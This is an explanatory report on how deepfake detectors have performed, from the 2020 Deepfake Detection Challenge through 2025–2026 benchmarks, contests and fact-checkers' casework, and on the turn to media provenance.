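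In March 2023, WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which is close to the forensic service the paper had proposed. It connects fact-checkers, journalists and civil society groups with forensic experts. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a Mexican case in which public detectors gave conflicting results on an original photo and a deepfake, and one flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, who had better tools, determined which image was fake. But some of its experts have declined cases because the recordings were too poor to analyse, and *TRIED* reports a persistent "detection equity gap" between what detectors can do and what they offer the people who most need them.

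## Have the results and later tests borne out the report's warnings?

The contest's results supported the report's main warning within three months. On the public test set, which Facebook made from the same pool of actors' footage as the training videos, the best model was 82.56 per cent accurate. On the black-box test set, the highest accuracy among the 2,114 participants was 65.18 per cent.

The rankings also changed. Selim Seferbekov, the winner, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the other four prizewinners had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. The public leader fell to 905th, and its accuracy dropped from about 83 per cent to about 57 per cent, according to Leibowicz and colleagues. Entrants had spent months adjusting their models to improve their public scores, so the leader had probably fitted its model too closely to the 4,000 public clips. Dolhansky and colleagues found,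 however, that across the whole field, entries that did well on the public set also tended to do well on the black-box set.

### Two halves of the black-box test set

The overall scores combine results that differ greatly between the clips Facebook made for the challenge and the clips it found on the internet. The table gives the log loss of the five prizewinners.

| Entrant | All clips | Made for the challenge | Found on the internet |
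|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| \WM/ | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NtechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |
| Answering 0.5 every time | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A log loss of *L* means that a model assigned the correct answer a typical probability of e^(−*L*) (strictly, the geometric mean). For Seferbekov's model, that is 82 per cent on the challenge clips and 52 per cent on the internet clips, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. NtechLab's model had the best score of the five on the challenge clips but did worse than guessing on the internet clips. Seferbekov's model ranked fourth of the five on the challenge clips and won because it did least badly on the internet clips.

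Facebook deliberately created some of the gap by adding makeup tutorials, paintings and other material that it expected to confuse detectors. But platform users upload makeup tutorials too, and the report had warned about detectors that work only on footage like their training data.

### What the 65 per cent measures

Facebook's results post gives 65.18 per cent as the winner's accuracy. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), a page the company published 13 days later, calls the same figure "average precision", which is a different measure. Accuracy is the share of clips that a detector classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, usually a probability of 0.5. To calculate average precision, which uses no fixed threshold, evaluators rank the clips from most to least suspicious and average the precision at each point down the list as the detector catches more of the fakes.

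The 65.18 per cent figure is more plausibly accuracy than average precision. Dolhansky and colleagues reported an average precision of up to 0.753 on the internet clips alone, and much better results on the challenge clips, so an average precision of 0.65 for both together would be strange. Seferbekov's winning model had a log loss of 0.198 on the challenge clips. Log loss is the average penalty per clip, and every wrong answer adds at least 0.693 to the total, so the model got at least 71 per cent of those clips right. If its accuracy on the whole test set was 65.18 per cent, its accuracy on the internet clips, which made up the other half, was at most 59 per cent.

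The figure is the detector's accuracy, the share of all clips it labelled correctly. It is also easy to misread as recall, the share of fakes the detector caught. A program that labelled every clip fake would have a recall of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 50 per cent on this test set.

Leibowicz and colleagues describe the clips that decided the prizes as data from the platform's real users, but only half of them came from the internet. The headline result therefore overstates how well the detectors worked on material that people had actually shared.

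### What carried over to real deepfakes

Facebook's researchers drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. Besides the average precision of 0.753, the best models reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.734 on the internet clips. This means they scored a randomly chosen deepfake higher than a randomly chosen genuine clip about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they had trained on videos of paid actors.

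This is compatible with a log loss close to that of guessing, because the models could partly rank clips by how likely they were to be fake but assigned them poor probabilities. When the threshold was high enough to catch only a tenth of the internet fakes, 98 per cent of the clips that Seferbekov's model flagged were fake, but this fell to 54 per cent when the threshold was low enough to catch nine tenths.

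A detector like that could be somewhat useful to a fact-checker, but it could not screen a platform's videos. When Dolhansky and colleagues counted each false alarm 100 times to account for how rare deepfakes are, precision fell steeply as soon as the models made mistakes.

### Political deepfakes in 2025

Five years later, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos posted on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The material came from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects mostly American cases. Ten professional labellers judged each item by eye. Researchers specialising in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful items against fact-checks and their own knowledge of the events, and dropped those they could not settle.

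The researchers used 12 academic detectors, three from a US defence research programme, nine commercial tools and ten general AI models that can interpret pictures. They did not retrain any of them, because they wanted to know what results an ordinary user would get.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the items were fake. A program that answered "fake" every time would have scored 86.2 per cent on the images and 81.5 per cent on the videos. One free model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, did this. None of the three commercial tools that accepted video or the four paid general models matched 81.5 per cent.

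AUC and the two kinds of error are more informative. The last column of this table follows from the paper's accuracy and error figures.

| Detector | AUC, images | AUC, videos | Fake videos missed | Genuine videos flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM (academic) | 74.8% | 69.8% | 4% | 82% |
| PG-FDD (academic) | 65.5% | 73.7% | 5% | 89% |
| AI or Not (commercial) | 95.0% | 59.4% | 17% | 59% |
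| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 94.5% | 78.0% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (general, paid) | 93.0% | 80.0% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-5 (general, paid) | 96.6% | 85.3% | 37% | 6% |

The academic detectors missed few fake videos because they called nearly everything fake. Hive made the opposite mistake and missed two thirds of the fakes. (The paper's text describes Hive's errors as genuine videos flagged as fake, but a program that calls everything fake scores zero on the same measure, so that measure must count missed fakes.) Either kind of tool would mislead a journalist who accepted its verdict without checking it. A different threshold might help, but users rarely have the verified local examples they would need to choose one.

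The image results are much better. Four commercial tools had an AUC above 94 per cent, and Reality Defender classified 93.5 per cent of the images correctly, well above the score from answering "fake" every time. The best academic detector reached an AUC of 74.8 per cent, and the three government-funded ones, trained on output from older image generators, did worse. One of them classified more than 99 per cent of the fake images as real.

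Lin and colleagues thought that the paid products did better because their makers kept updating them with newer examples. They also suggested that some general models look things up online, which would mean fact-checking a famous fake instead of finding traces of forgery in it. That is a legitimate way to verify a video, but it would help much less with a new one. Not every commercial tool did well, though. BrandWell had an image AUC of 39.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

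This test was hard and in some ways unfair. The academic detectors had been trained mainly on faces, while the collection included cheapfakes, memes and scenes with unaltered faces. It also had very few genuine videos (32 judging by the scores, 27 according to the text), so a handful of errors changes the last column considerably. Still, the mixture is close to what fact-checkers see, and the Partnership had recommended testing on such material. The best academic result on video, 73.7 per cent, is almost the same as the best AUC on the internet clips in 2020. The two test sets are too different to compare directly, and forgers had better tools by 2025, so detectors may well have improved somewhat despite the similar scores.

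### Newer contests

SAFE, a contest that ended at a computer vision conference in 2025, tested the detection of videos generated entirely by AI, rather than face swaps. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues report in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* that 12 teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days. The organisers used 13 video generators and matched their output to genuine footage from 21 sources, including dashboard cameras, wildlife cameras, lectures and dance clips, for a total of about 6,000 samples.

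Several rules addressed weaknesses of the DFDC. The organisers released no contest data, and kept seven of the generators and 11 of the genuine sources off the public leaderboard. Each detector had to answer "real" or "generated", so teams had to choose a workable threshold in advance. The final score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine videos passed, so a detector that always gave the same answer would score only 50 per cent. The paper cites the Partnership's 2020 report as one of the analyses that drew attention to the conditions detectors face in real use.

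The top teams' detectors did well on unaltered clips and worked surprisingly well on clips from generators they had not been trained on, a clear improvement on 2020. But performance dropped when the organisers applied 14 common alterations, such as compression, resizing, added captions and filming the screen with a webcam. Most videos that reach a fact-checker have been altered in at least one of these ways.

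Lin and colleagues found that further compression, blurring and similar changes made little difference to most detectors, probably because their material came from social media and had already lost much of its fine detail.

The NTIRE 2026 deepfake contest focused on damaged images. Its 337 participants trained detectors to recognise face swaps and similar manipulations in still images (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, 2026). The public test had 1,000 images, half of them fake, and used noise, blur, compression and overlays. The organisers then ran the best entries on 1,000 more images, which included another forgery method and two kinds of damage that entrants had not seen.

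The winning team, ShallowReal, had an AUC of 0.922 on the public test and 0.917 on the private one. AntInternational led the public test with 0.923 but scored 0.869 on the private one. That put it third, a much smaller fall than the DFDC leader's drop to 905th. The strongest entries started from large vision models already trained on huge, varied collections of pictures, which probably made them less dependent on the quirks of one dataset. The fourth-placed team, HCMUS-Aqua, was still using Facebook's DFDC videos six years later, as one of its 14 training datasets.

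However, NTIRE's private test departed less from familiar material than the DFDC's did. All the images in both NTIRE tests came from one collection of celebrity faces, and there was no video. A sister contest on AI-generated images had more than 500 registered participants and over 250,000 images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) concluded that performance had improved substantially but the problem was "not yet solved".

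Detectors still tend to fail on kinds of fakes that are missing from their training data. In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) made a collection of high-quality deepfakes and found that leading detectors did not generalise to it without retraining. In a test cited by anlen and Wojciak, which used deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, open-source detectors improved significantly after further training on representative examples. Detectors therefore need constant maintenance, which has to be funded.

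### A benchmark with no training set

Two of the committee's members, Microsoft and WITNESS, later worked with Northwestern University on a different way of testing detectors. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argued that the datasets from earlier detection challenges had "a lot of depth but little breadth". The DFDC had more than 100,000 fake clips from eight methods. The new benchmark launched with only ten videos from each of 27 generators and 250 images from each of 43. It also included 40,000 audio fakes and some images altered to fool detectors.

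The benchmark deliberately includes few videos per generator, which makes it easier to update and leaves developers too little material to train a detector on. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026. Roca and colleagues forbid training on the data but admit that they cannot prevent it. They therefore advise organisations not to use the benchmark when choosing a commercial product, because a detector trained on the data would seem better than it is.

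WITNESS contributed real cases, which forensic experts had labelled as likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconsistent. They used the last label when poor quality, heavy compression or unfamiliar language kept them from reaching a conclusion. The DFDC had no such category, and every clip in it had a known answer. The 2025 paper explains how the organisers think testing should work, but it gives no detector scores, so it doesn't show how well current detectors perform.

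### Cases from fact-checkers

The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, WITNESS's service for fact-checkers and journalists, provides evidence of how detection works outside a contest. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reported that 36 per cent of the cases the Force analysed did not yield reliable results, for reasons such as poor media quality and unrepresentative training data.

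The figure is not a failure rate for detectors in general, because people send the Force cases they could not settle themselves, and easy ones are probably scarce. The figure also means the Force got reliable results in most of these difficult cases. Detectors did well, for example, on a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, in which he spoke directly to the camera with no background noise.

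The failures look much like those WITNESS had predicted when it joined the committee. Because of poor video quality, the tools failed on a clip that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Compression and a lack of darker-skinned faces in training data hampered analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video. In Sudan, experts had trouble with a recording of a walkie-talkie conversation because radio speech has different frequencies from the audio in the training data.

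*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes more recent cases. In one, someone had filmed a monitor playing security camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The re-recording had removed much of the detail that detectors use, and many detectors look for faces, so they are of little use on footage of an explosion. In Georgia, a tool flagged a genuine video, used as evidence against protesters, because somebody had blurred parts of it and added a red circle. Human experts recognised these changes as ordinary editing.

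Fact-checkers increasingly have to defend genuine recordings too. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts found it authentic but struggled to produce evidence that would persuade others, because failing to find signs of manipulation does not prove there was none. Wojciak and anlen think false claims of this kind are growing faster than AI manipulation itself, but they give no figures.

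WITNESS turned these lessons into TRIED, a checklist for judging detectors. It covers performance in real conditions, explanation, access, fairness, maintenance and how well a tool fits with other ways of checking media. Several items repeat the Partnership's advice from 2020, and the problems behind them persist. One fact-checker could not use a voice tool because it required programming in Python. Others said confidence scores were still hard to interpret. A public detector correctly labelled an AI-generated image but gave a different result after someone cropped the image or lowered its resolution.

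### The committee after the contest, and the turn to provenance

The committee continued after the contest ended, and Meedan later joined it. According to anlen and Wojciak, the Partnership later issued guidance on the provenance of synthetic media as well as its detection and, with WITNESS, called for fairer access to detection tools.

Provenance had been on the agenda since the London workshop of May 2019. When Facebook announced the results, it wrote that context and provenance "may be the way to improve" detection. In 2021, Leibowicz and colleagues paired their proposal for hidden signatures with watermarks and ways to obtain people's consent. They cited two industry projects that were developing standards for provenance records, the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin. They also cited early research in which a watermark in a generator's training data reappeared in everything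 the generator produced.

Their reasoning was partly defensive, because they expected detection to stop working once generated video no longer contained telltale flaws. The SAFE results show that this had not happened by 2025, at least for uncompressed, unedited clips. A signature that a tool adds on purpose is also much easier to find than an accidental flaw. A record made at the moment of capture could help people like the Ghanaian fact-checkers, who needed to show that a video was real.

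Provenance also has weaknesses. Leibowicz and colleagues warned that it could put journalists and human rights defenders at risk. Lin and colleagues worried that once platforms label some AI content, users will trust whatever has no label. Wojciak and anlen wrote at the end of 2025 that provenance was still far from widely or consistently adopted. Even wide adoption would not have settled the Borhan Street case, because filming a monitor produces a new file without the original's metadata.
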